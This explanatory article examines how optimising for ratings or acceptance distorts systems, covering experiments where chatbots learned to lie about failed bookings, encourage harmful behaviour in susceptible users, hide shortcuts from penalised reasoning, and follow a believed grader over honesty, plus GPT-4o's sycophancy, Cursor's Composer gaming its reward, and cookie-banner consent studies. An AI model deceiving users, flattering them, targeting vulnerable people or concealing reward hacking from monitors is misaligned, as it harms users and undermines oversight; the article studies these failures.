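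The original model had behaved well except in some of the advice about risks. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

The booking assistant is a clear case of proxy gaming. Short-term satisfaction rose because users couldn't see the failure. A person who arrives at the hotel will discover it, but only after their rating has influenced the optimisation.

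### When only a few users are susceptible

Most people seeking help with a gambling problem would probably not rate a chatbot highly for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, some of whom gave high ratings to harmful encouragement and the rest to good advice. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

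Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This was the best way to raise the average rating, because each group received the replies it rated highly.

The word "gullible" may have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried replacing it with an arbitrary clue. Half the users in this population were susceptible and liked red, while the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use the colours faster than it had learned to use the original profiles. In another version, the two groups started with identical profiles and messages, so the chatbot had to identify the susceptible users from the conversation. It made more mistakes, but it still gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

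This kind of harm is hard to find by checking a sample of conversations. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 20 conversations at random has about a two in three chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Published benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not help much either. When Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through them, the scores often barely changed, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

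The same could happen with an interface that adapts to each person. A reinforcement learner on the news site might learn to show the version with the hidden refusal option only to readers with small phones, because they rarely find the "Settings" link, and average satisfaction would hardly change.

### Two attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety training to each round, using examples from two public collections of good and bad chatbot replies. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data. This is probably because general examples of good behaviour don't contradict what the model had learned about how to treat one kind of user. The safety training did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those would have thought the model was safer.

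They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including a simple question about harm, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In one version, the chatbot also trained on the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

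The booking assistant shows how filtering can go wrong. With a judge in place, it stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to reject. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this made little difference.

The judge had in effect become part of the proxy, and the chatbot was now learning to get high ratings in ways that GPT-4o-mini would let through. A judge can easily recognise a flat lie about a booking, but a question about the weather might be helpful, and it looks suspicious only to someone who notices that it always follows an error.

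In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. Williams and colleagues found that it had learned from borderline conversations that passed the filter. A slightly too encouraging reply may be acceptable by itself, but training on many of them can move a model well past the point where the judge would filter out its replies. A stronger judge would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but it would have the same difficulty with borderline cases.

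### Penalising what the model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but checking that reasoning may not expose bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked a model from the therapy experiment to reason in a private scratchpad. It nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading what the user had written, so a reviewer who checked only whether the reasoning sounded caring would have approved it.

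Training on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

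Suppose that the signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would then be 126 at the end. The number that the model took without mentioning them would rise from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would fall from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the mentions would conclude that the model was taking slightly fewer shortcuts.

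A comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning showed no such fall in mentions, which suggests that the penalty caused it. This was one small run, and the effect may be smaller in other models, since Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Still, the result is a reason for design teams to be cautious about scoring the explanations that a model writes for its interfaces. Chen and colleagues' annotators learned a lot from explanations that openly mentioned urgency and sales. If training had penalised those words, the models might have kept the red buttons and given a more innocent reason for them, such as cheerfulness.

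### Acting on beliefs about the scorer

The chatbots in the rating experiments learned which replies scored well. A more capable model might also infer how the scoring works and apply that inference in new situations. This is hard to detect because, whenever the score accurately reflects what developers want, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims for what they want.

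In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the automated grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

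| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage of training, whether the model kept its word depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The team also tested trivial coding style choices, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, and the model again followed the grader's preference more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and left the grader out, the results stayed roughly flat. This suggests that the model was not just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

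If this carries over to design work, an agent might follow its scorer instead of a prompt that names human values. For example, the news site's designers might ask an agent for a respectful dialog while their system scores its drafts by how quickly users agree. An agent that has learned to follow the scorer might then produce a dialog that gets quick agreement and describe it as respectful. This is a possibility rather than a finding, because Højmark and colleagues did not test interface design and the versions they studied were not the o3 that OpenAI released.

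Reinforcement learning seems to matter less for some models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from its initial training on text and from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies. The researchers did not expect this and warn against applying it to other models. The two results can both be true, since they concern different models and different behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which may eventually help explain why models differ.

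### What simulated ratings cannot show

Williams and colleagues did not use real users, partly because it would be unethical to let a chatbot encourage real addictions. Their experiments show that training will exploit a weakness in the ratings if one exists, but not how common such weaknesses are. The 2% figure was a setting in the experiment, and the real share of people who would reward harmful encouragement could be higher or much lower.

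In three of the four settings, the simulated user was also the model that the chatbot started from, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some of what the chatbot learned may therefore have been how to get high ratings from that model, possibly with wording that would not affect a person's rating. The simulation also scored every conversation, whereas real people rate only a few of theirs, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

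The simulated booking conversations also ended after a couple of exchanges, so no user turned up at a hotel without a room. Real customers who did would complain, ask for refunds and warn other people. Real booking systems fail only occasionally, so the training data would contain fewer rewarded lies, although each failure would create the same incentive to lie.

The booking result still seems the most likely to hold for real people, because it depends mainly on what users can see, and anyone who believes a booking succeeded has good reason to be pleased. The therapy result depends on a language model's guess about how vulnerable people would rate advice, which may be wrong. Williams and colleagues also point to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who evaluated them. That study involved real people, but the stakes were lower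 and they were judging answers for researchers rather than using a product themselves.

A team could measure part of the gap on its own site without putting anyone at risk. The news site could ask a few hundred readers to rate a consent dialog right after using it, then show them what they had agreed to and where the refuse button was, and ask for a second rating. If the second ratings were much lower, the first ones had depended on what readers failed to notice.

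## Randomised studies of consent dialogs

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different consent dialogs and recorded their choices. Most of these dialogs are cookie banners, which ask permission to store small files that let a site, and often its advertising partners, recognise the same browser later. The results help show what designers can infer about people's wishes from whether, and how quickly, they accept.

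### Six banners in a week of browsing

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, recruited US adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants installed a Chrome extension that displayed its own consent banners, replacing a site's banner if there was one. The extension picked one of six designs at random for each new site. It then tried to pass the person's answer on to the site, so the choices could have real consequences. The main analysis covers 563 people, who first visited 20 sites chosen by the researchers and then browsed as usual for a week.

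The neutral banner listed "settings", "accept" and "reject" in that order and the same colour. One design moved "accept" to the top, another moved "reject" to the top, and a third put "accept" at the top and greyed out the other buttons. Of the last two designs, one removed "reject" from the first screen and the other removed "accept", so anyone who wanted the missing option had to open the settings. Every banner also had an X that closed it.

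| Choice | Neutral banner, chosen sites | Change after hiding "reject" (points) | Neutral banner, ordinary browsing | Change after hiding "reject" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 65% | +8.3 | 61% | +5.4 |
| Reject all | 24% | −17.8 | 14% | −9.4 |
| Accept some | 3% | +5.6 | 3% | +2.1 |
| Close the banner | 8% | +3.9 | 22% | +1.9 |

Hiding "reject" cut refusals by about three-quarters on the chosen sites and two-thirds in ordinary browsing. Acceptance rose much less, because some people closed the banner or picked individual settings instead. A team that tracked only the acceptance rate would see a gain of five to eight percentage points and could miss that most refusals had disappeared.

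*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) had reported a larger effect on acceptance, 22 to 23 percentage points, in an experiment with 40 people. The small sample makes that figure less precise, and the two studies used different banners, but the effect was in the same direction in both.

Hiding "accept" had a bigger effect than hiding "reject". In ordinary browsing, it lowered acceptance by 43 percentage points, but refusals rose by only 9 points, while closing the dialog rose by 30. Most of the people who would have accepted apparently had no strong preference about tracking and just wanted to get to the page.

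The colour and order of the buttons had little effect on acceptance. Putting "accept" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points in ordinary browsing but had no clear effect on the chosen sites. Greying out the other buttons as well made no further measurable difference.

### Why people accepted

Among people who accepted all cookies, 38.6% said they trusted the website, 21.9% said accepting was easier, and 17.6% said they wanted the site to work properly. The economist Ginger Jin (2026), discussing the study at the US Federal Trade Commission, wondered whether an acceptance rate of 61% to 65% was too high, given how often people say in surveys that they worry about privacy. She also asked whether people accept because they like what cookies do or because they fear losing something if they refuse. This fear seems to be common. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie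 Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which 48% of users believed that declining would block or break the site.

"Accept all" also combines several permissions. Of the few participants who chose individual settings, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functionality, but only 7% allowed them for selecting and delivering adverts. People who open the settings probably care more about privacy than most, so the 7% can't be taken as an estimate for everyone. But some of those who clicked "accept all" may have wanted a working site and put up with the advertising, which is the only purpose the news site's dialog covers.

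The participants may have been unusually relaxed about tracking, since they had agreed to let researchers record their browsing. A revised version of *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of 320 of the participants, 471 other Americans and 471 Europeans. The three groups rated the importance of privacy similarly, averaging about 4.4 out of 5. This is somewhat reassuring, but everyone in the survey came from Prolific, and in the main experiment people's stated concern about privacy predicted their choices only weakly.

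### What people meant by closing the banner

Closing the banner was the second most common choice in ordinary browsing. At the end of the study, 52.2% of participants said that closing a banner meant refusing cookies, although websites in the United States normally treat it as acceptance. Another 21.7% thought it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure or gave no clear answer.

On average, participants clicked to refuse 16% of the time and closed the banner 26% of the time. From the answers about beliefs, Farronato and colleagues inferred what participants intended when they closed the banner, and estimated that participants wanted to refuse about 30% of the time overall. Counting only refusal clicks therefore captured about half of the intended refusals.

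### Putting a dollar value on a banner

Farronato and colleagues then built a model to estimate how well different consent policies would serve people's preferences. It gives each action a utility, a number for how much a person wants it. Refusing is the reference point, with a utility of 0. Accepting has a utility of θ, which is negative for people who dislike tracking. Opening the settings menu lowers utility by C. Closing the banner has a utility of θ times the person's estimate of the probability that closing means acceptance, plus a convenience term that grows over the week.

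The probability that a person takes action k is

P(k) = e^u(k) / (sum of e^u over all four actions),

where u(k) is the utility of that action. People usually take the action they like best, but not always. Choices on the neutral banner reveal θ, and the designs with a missing button reveal C.

The estimates sort users into three groups. "Acceptors" make up 45% and have a θ of 2.66. "Rejectors" make up 18% and have a θ of −4.96. The other 37% are "discerners", who have a θ of 1.21 and are more willing to choose individual settings.

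By these estimates, a rejector on the third day of the study who believes that closing a banner means refusal has a 44% chance of clicking "reject" on the neutral banner and a 53% chance of closing it. If the site hides "reject", this person has a 5% chance of refusing through the settings and a 90% chance of closing the banner. If that site also treats closing as acceptance, it tracks this person nearly every time, while they believe they have refused.

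The model accounts for such mistakes by letting beliefs determine what people do, then counting what they actually get:

surplus = log(sum of e^u) + sum of P(k) × d(k).

The first term is the value a person expects from having these options. In the second term, d(k) is the difference between an action's actual value and the value the person expected from it. For the rejector who closes the banner, d(k) is −4.96.

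Farronato and colleagues converted utility into dollars by valuing the extra 4.07 seconds people took to open the settings. For someone who earns $42 an hour and visits 53 sites a week, that time is worth about $2.50 a week. All other dollar values in the model depend on this conversion.

| Policy | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden, closing means acceptance (common in the US) | $2.03 | $2.69 | −$2.63 | $3.43 |
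| Neutral banner, closing means refusal | $2.58 | $2.66 | $0.91 | $3.28 |
| Neutral banner, closing means acceptance | $2.65 | $2.92 | −$0.12 | $3.63 |
| The same, and people know what closing means | $2.89 | $3.10 | $0.60 | $3.73 |
| One choice for the whole browser | $6.63 | $6.94 | $5.03 | $7.01 |

The amounts are per person per week, and only the differences between them mean anything.

### Acceptance by default

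Among the banners, the best policy was a neutral design that treats closing the banner as acceptance. Given people's existing beliefs, it beat the same design with refusal as the default by only seven cents a week. Acceptors gain 26 cents from acceptance by default and discerners gain 35, but rejectors lose $1.03. If a dollar to a rejector counted about 1.4 times as much as a dollar to anyone else, refusal by default would rank higher. The ranking depends on an ethical judgement about how to weigh a small loss of convenience for many people against unwanted tracking for a few.

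The comparison also leaves out a neutral banner that treats closing as refusal and makes this clear. Telling people what closing means adds 24 cents when it means acceptance, but Farronato and colleagues give no figure for when it means refusal. Including this banner could reduce or reverse the difference.

The paper's description of the model also swaps the two shares, apparently through a misprint, giving 52% for people who think closing means acceptance and 22% for those who think it means refusal. If the calculations contain the same mistake, the results that involve closing would change.

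### One choice for the whole browser

The gap between banners and a browser-level choice is much larger. With a browser-level choice, a person decides once whether to accept all cookies, refuse them or allow certain kinds, and the browser sends that decision to every site. This option is worth $3.74 a week more than the best banner, even if everyone knows what closing that banner means.

Most of the gain from using one cookie setting on every site comes from saving time. People spent an average of 7.34 seconds on the neutral banner in ordinary browsing. Over 53 sites, the number visited in a week, that time is worth about $4 at the average US wage of $36 an hour. Some people dislike having the same setting everywhere, and participants were less willing to accept cookies on adult, political and government sites than in online shops. But in the model, even people who want different settings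 for different sites gain more from the saved time than they lose in control.

This result doesn't depend much on the wage. Farronato and colleagues calculate that a banner would match the browser-level choice only if it took 0.64 seconds, and Lin puts the break-even value of time at $3.10 an hour.

The time savings from choosing once in the browser depend on websites respecting that choice. Jin points out that after Apple started requiring apps to ask before tracking people, some companies turned to new pop-ups or to fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its technical details. If websites did the same, the time savings would last only until the new pop-ups arrived. The model also assumes that everyone answers and that the browser presents the choice neutrally, but a browser maker that earns money from advertising would have the same reason as websites to hide "refuse all".

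### Serving preferences or obtaining a decision

In this model, a browser that accepted all cookies without asking users would score $5.81 a week, and one that refused them all without asking would score $4.98. Both scores are higher than any banner's, because users spend no time responding to a banner.

Farronato and colleagues prefer a policy that lets people choose, but they judge each policy by how well it serves people's preferences. In slides for a talk at the Federal Trade Commission, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) conclude that "many consumers are happy to accept cookies" and recommend making defaults clear and encouraging a single choice for all sites.

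Others hold that silence is not consent, however people feel about tracking. European regulators disagree about what silence means. According to Farronato and colleagues, those in France and Luxembourg treat it as refusal, while those in Italy and Sweden treat it as indecision. Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* that the law should require actual comprehension, and that companies could test it affordably with methods they already use in online ethics training.

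Suppose two readers close the news site's dialog and the site starts tracking both. One doesn't mind, and the other thinks she has refused. If respect means serving people's preferences, the site has wronged only the second reader. If it means obtaining a real decision, the site has wronged both, because neither gave permission. Better data would not settle this, because a site that could predict every reader's preference perfectly would satisfy the first view but still not have obtained anyone's decision.

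Defenders of the preference view can reply, with good reason, that people who must answer 53 dialogs a week mostly answer without deciding. In the study by Bielova and colleagues, half of the people who accepted said they did so out of habit. Requiring an answer on every site would therefore take up a lot of time and produce few real decisions.

But the evidence that people are happy to accept comes largely from clicks on these same banners. If many people click out of habit or fear that the site will break, their clicks are weak evidence of preferences too. Acceptance by default also burdens the people who object most, and more than half of users believe that closing a banner protects them from tracking.

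Acceptance by default seems hard to defend as a form of respect while so many people misunderstand it. The case for it would be stronger if people knew that closing the banner counted as acceptance, but even then a site could not be sure whether someone had closed it to agree or just to see the page.

A browser-level choice should appeal to both sides because it saves time and people might think about a question they only have to answer once. A one-minute comprehension test would take someone 53 minutes a week if they had to pass it on every site, but only one minute in total if they took it when setting up a browser. In the main study, 62.4% of participants preferred a browser-level choice and 13.4% preferred to choose site by site. Lin's follow-up found that 82.6% rated it as good as or better than their favourite banner. The two sides would disagree again if browsers came with a preset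 choice that most people never looked at.

### An experiment for the French regulator

CNIL, the French data protection authority, wanted evidence about French users to use in its decisions and guidance on consent banners. To provide it, Bielova and colleagues ran an online experiment with 3,947 people in France. They asked participants to find details such as a product's colour or battery life on three fictitious shopping websites, which participants believed were real. Each person saw one of six banner designs on the first two sites and the neutral design on the third.

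One design removed "decline" from the first screen. Two others highlighted either "accept" or "decline". Another replaced the button labels with "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", and the last used traffic-light colours and symbols such as a shield.

| Banner on the first site | Refused or customised | Time on the banner | Satisfied with the banner | Satisfied with their choice |
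|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 4.1 s | 78% | 54% |
| "Decline" hidden | 4% | 4.0 s | 72% | 44% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | 3.8 s | 82% | 55% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 4.2 s | 81% | 58% |
| Labels about tracking | 47% | 5.7 s | 82% | 64% |
| Traffic lights | 38% | 5.7 s | 84% | 64% |

Highlighting "accept" made no difference to refusals, which fits the small effects of colour in the American study. But highlighting "decline" doubled the share who refused or customised. Farronato and colleagues did not test a highlighted "reject" button, so the two studies don't conflict. Bielova and colleagues suggest that most people already accept out of habit, so emphasising "accept" changes little, while an unfamiliar emphasis on "decline" may make them stop and think. Highlighting "decline" may also just start a new habit of clicking the brightest button.

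In a survey after the task, 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way, and others said it depended on how companies would use the data. Bielova and colleagues therefore estimate that between 31% and 48% should refuse or customise, and note that the last three designs come close to this range. This is suggestive, but a design could produce the right overall rate even if the wrong people refuse. A better test would compare each person's click with their survey answer. The label "Accept to be tracked" is also a nudge, since it mentions a drawback of accepting and none of the benefits.

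Satisfaction with the banner was a poor indicator of how its design affected refusals. It was 82% for both the highlighted "accept" button and the labels about tracking, although refusals were 18% with the highlighted button and 47% with the labels. Even with "decline" hidden, 72% were satisfied. An optimiser that used this rating would probably avoid hiding the button, but the rating would barely distinguish between the other designs.

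The question about people's own choice separated the designs better. The researchers reminded participants what they had chosen before asking whether they were satisfied with it, so the answers are closer to a measure of regret. Of those who had declined, 78% were satisfied with their choice, compared with 48% of those who had accepted. Much of the difference between banners may reflect how many people declined on each. If everyone who declined or customised were 78% likely to be satisfied and everyone else 48% likely, satisfaction would be about 49% for the hidden button and 62% for the tracking labels, which accounts for 13 of the 20 points observed between them. The labels may have helped people do what they wanted, or declining may sound like the responsible answer when a survey asks about it.

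Earlier banners also affected later choices. On the third site, where everyone saw the neutral banner, 19% of people who had seen it all along refused or customised. The share was 10% among those who had met the hidden "decline" button twice, and 36% among those who had seen the labels about tracking. Farronato and colleagues found no such carry-over in their pilot tests, and the French experiment measured it only minutes later. But if the effect lasts, readers' answers to the news site's dialog partly reflect the banners they saw on other sites that day, and a fair design may get a high acceptance rate because other sites used unfair designs.

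### A banner that stays on the screen

The UK's Department for Education runs Teaching Vacancies, a website where schools advertise jobs. More than 10,000 schools were using it by 2019 (Brown, 2019, *Using digital channels to promote the Teaching Vacancies service*). The team wanted more visitors to accept analytics cookies, which record how people use a site, to get better data. They tested six designs in each of two rounds, with 254,756 users in total (Teaching Vacancies, *A/B test*). They also checked whether a more intrusive banner put people off searching for jobs, viewing them or creating accounts.

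In the second round, 33% of users opted in with the government's standard banner, which had an explicit "reject" button, compared with 26% with the site's old banner, where opting out meant following a link to another screen. The team thought this might be because the standard banner took up more space on a phone. These percentages exclude people who left after the first page.

The team then made the standard banner "sticky", so it stayed in view as people scrolled. Opt-in rose from 33% to 53%, and moving the sticky banner to the bottom of the screen raised it to 68%. The share of people who clicked "reject" also rose, from 2.6% to 5.3% and then to 6.5%.

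Among people who clicked "accept" or "reject", the share who accepted hardly changed, from 93% with the ordinary banner to 91% with both the sticky banner and the sticky banner at the bottom. The sticky banner seems to have worked by getting more people to answer. Some may not have noticed the ordinary banner, and others may have clicked to get the sticky one out of the way. Either button would have done that, so impatience alone doesn't explain why so many chose "accept", though habit might. Analytics cookies on a government jobs site are also easier to accept than advertising cookies on a news site.

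The team also tested a dialog that covered the whole page until people answered. Users could accept with one button but had to open a separate page to set a preference, and 98% of those who stayed opted in. The team chose the standard banner at the bottom of the screen instead, partly because of what they called limited evidence that the full-page dialog discouraged people from choosing carefully. An optimiser that maximised opt-in would have picked the full-page dialog.

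### What acceptance rate and speed can indicate

Across these studies, acceptance ranged from under a fifth of visits, when "accept" was behind the settings, to 98%. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study, concluded that under 0.1% of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if banners switched everything off by default and asked about each purpose separately. The sites, samples and types of cookie differed, but none of these numbers can be taken as the share of people who want tracking.

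Differences in acceptance rates between designs are more informative than the rates themselves. In a randomised test, they show that the design changed what people did, and the kind of change can suggest why. If a site removes the refuse button and acceptance rises, the obvious explanation is that some people couldn't find the way to refuse. If it makes both buttons easier to see and both get more clicks, as on Teaching Vacancies, the rise has a more innocent explanation. Acceptance goes up in both cases, so a team also has to record refusals, closed banners and unanswered banners to tell them apart.

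A high acceptance rate on a neutral banner is some evidence that people are willing, but it doesn't show that they understand the request. In the French survey, only 48% knew that companies could sell the data collected through cookies.

Speed is even less connected to people's wishes. In the American study, hiding "reject" had no statistically significant effect on the average time people spent on the banner. In the French study, the average was 4.1 seconds for the neutral banner and 4.0 seconds with "decline" hidden. These averages include every answer, but most answers were acceptances, so they only approximate how quickly people agreed. Hiding the button doesn't slow down someone who was going to accept anyway, and few of those who wanted to refuse kept looking for it.

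Choosing the French banner by speed alone would have favoured the one with the highlighted "accept" button, at 3.8 seconds, followed by the one with the hidden "decline" button. The banners with tracking labels and traffic lights would have come last, at 5.7 seconds, although people were most satisfied with the choices they made on those two.

Slowness isn't a good proxy either. Bielova and colleagues suggest that the extra time on these two banners came from surprise or reflection, but people can also spend time looking for a button. In the American study, hiding "accept" added about two seconds on the chosen sites and one second in ordinary browsing, and opening the settings raised the time by more than half. People closed the neutral banner without answering more often in ordinary browsing than on the chosen sites, yet they took longer over it (7.34 seconds against 5.25), probably because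 they were paying attention to something else.

Researchers can ask people directly how much they thought about a choice. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw screenshots of eight requests they had just answered on news sites, then rated how much they had deliberated and how much control they felt they had. People may not remember a two-second decision very accurately, but they can still report having answered without making a decision.

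The most useful time to measure is how long users take to refuse. On the French banner with "decline" hidden, declining took up to 17 seconds, while the average time for all users was 4.0 seconds. The news site would need to time refusals separately to see the problem. It would also need to count them, since most people who want to refuse may give up before they finish.

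## Deployed systems and the measures they were tuned to

Companies that sell consent software also test banners on real visitors, usually to get more people to accept. Their reports, and accounts from other companies, regulators and courts, describe what happened when businesses tuned real products to a measure.

### Consent banners that learn who accepts

The news site's optimiser already exists as a commercial product. consentmanager's *Spotlight Feature* describes software that rotates several banner designs, which can differ in colour, wording or the combination of buttons. The customer chooses whether to optimise for acceptance rate, bounce rate (the share of visitors who leave without going further) or both. As results come in, the software shows the better-scoring designs more often. It also learns which design scores best with each audience, so it might show one banner to people on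 phones, another to visitors from France and a third to people using Chrome.

The firm reports a 15% rise in acceptance. It doesn't describe its method or give a starting rate, and the rise could be relative or in percentage points. A site that began at 60% would end at 69% if the rise is relative and at 75% if it is in percentage points.

None of the available goals measures whether visitors understood the request. Including bounce rate gives some protection against a banner so irritating that people leave, but it doesn't count readers who give up looking for the refuse button and click "Accept". The software sorts visitors by device, so it could also learn to hide the refuse link only from people on phones. consentmanager reports no such problem, and its 15% may have come entirely from clearer banners.

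*Test for Success* (2021), from the larger vendor OneTrust, describes tests for the courier company DHL. The banner that earned the most opt-ins was left-aligned and displayed its full text, and DHL's opt-in rate reportedly rose by 40%. This winner is more reassuring because displaying the full text is hard to call deceptive, and OneTrust also tells customers to keep their designs within local legal guidelines. But a vendor with many customers will naturally advertise one with a large gain, so the figure is a poor guide to what a typical site would get.

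### The fault that raised Bing's numbers

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an older case, in which a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor results. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Among the users affected by the bug, searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%. People searched again because the first results were useless, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked relevant by comparison.

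The team knew about the bug, so nobody mistook the figures for success, but an optimiser set to raise either figure would have kept the bug. Bing had assigned users to the two versions at random, which makes this better evidence than most cases from real products.

Kohavi and colleagues worked out what had gone wrong by splitting the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session.

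A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment can't measure how a change affects the number of users, because the experimenters decide how many users see each version. Sessions per user should go up, since satisfied people come back. Searches per session should usually go down, because people want to find things quickly, although a fall can also mean that they gave up.

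Suppose a bug cut sessions per user by 2% and raised searches per session by 12.5% (invented figures). Total searches would rise by about 10%, even though people came back less often.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of the measure it uses to judge experiments. Kohavi and colleagues also advised against using revenue as a measure without other constraints. Sessions per user is still a proxy, and it probably suits a search engine better than the news site, because an unhappy user can switch search engines in seconds. A team using a slow measure also can't always get a clear answer by waiting. For several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment for longer didn't make the estimated effect more precise.

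Amazon took longer to notice a similar problem. glinden (2012), a blogger who had worked there, recalled that pop-up adverts won A/B tests because they brought in more revenue in the very short term. They stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were reducing customers' long-term happiness and revenue. The pop-ups worked as their designers intended, so there was no bug to make anyone suspicious. In that respect, a consent dialog with a hidden refuse button is more like the pop-ups than the Bing bug.

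### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Williams and colleagues had already produced similar behaviour with simulated ratings, but the GPT-4o update affected real users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates with reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals, which measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data.

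Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

In a hypothetical example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on signals that favour agreeable replies, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.95.

| Weight on signals that favour agreeable replies | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
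|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.740 | 0.670 |
| 30% | 0.710 | 0.705 |
| 40% | 0.680 | 0.740 |

If two changes each add ten points to that weight, the honest reply still scores higher with either change alone, but training favours flattery when both are made. A team that tested the changes separately would therefore approve each one.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model looked good before launch, as did a small A/B test that tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on the kind of rating OpenAI had used in training the model.

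OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model in sessions it informally calls "vibe checks", partly to judge whether replies feel respectful. Some of the testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no pre-launch evaluation measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive numbers and launched the model.

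OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown that the model was sycophantic, and OpenAI changed its system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

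OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It didn't announce that it would stop using thumbs ratings, which it considers often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's account is unusually candid, but the company calls its explanation an "early assessment", and several things changed at once. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal while keeping everything else the same, which would show how much that signal contributed.

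### Coding assistants and accepted suggestions

Programming tools that suggest code have an obvious proxy, which is whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. In 2025 the makers of Cursor, a code editor, described training their suggestion model on this response. An accepted suggestion earned a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earned −0.25, and making no suggestion earned 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the average reward for a suggestion is

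0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor's code-suggestion model earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This seems a considerate way to use acceptance, because the reward includes a penalty for interrupting people. Acceptance still doesn't measure whether the code was any good, since a programmer may accept a line and find the fault a week later.

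In 2026, Cursor reported that Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, had learned to game a reward based on real users' reactions. The training process had been discarding cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The team changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing much less often.

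Both tricks worked because the score left out certain outcomes, much as agreement speed leaves out people who refuse. Clarifying questions are often good, so someone reading a few conversations might have thought Composer was becoming more careful.

### How people rated advice they might regret

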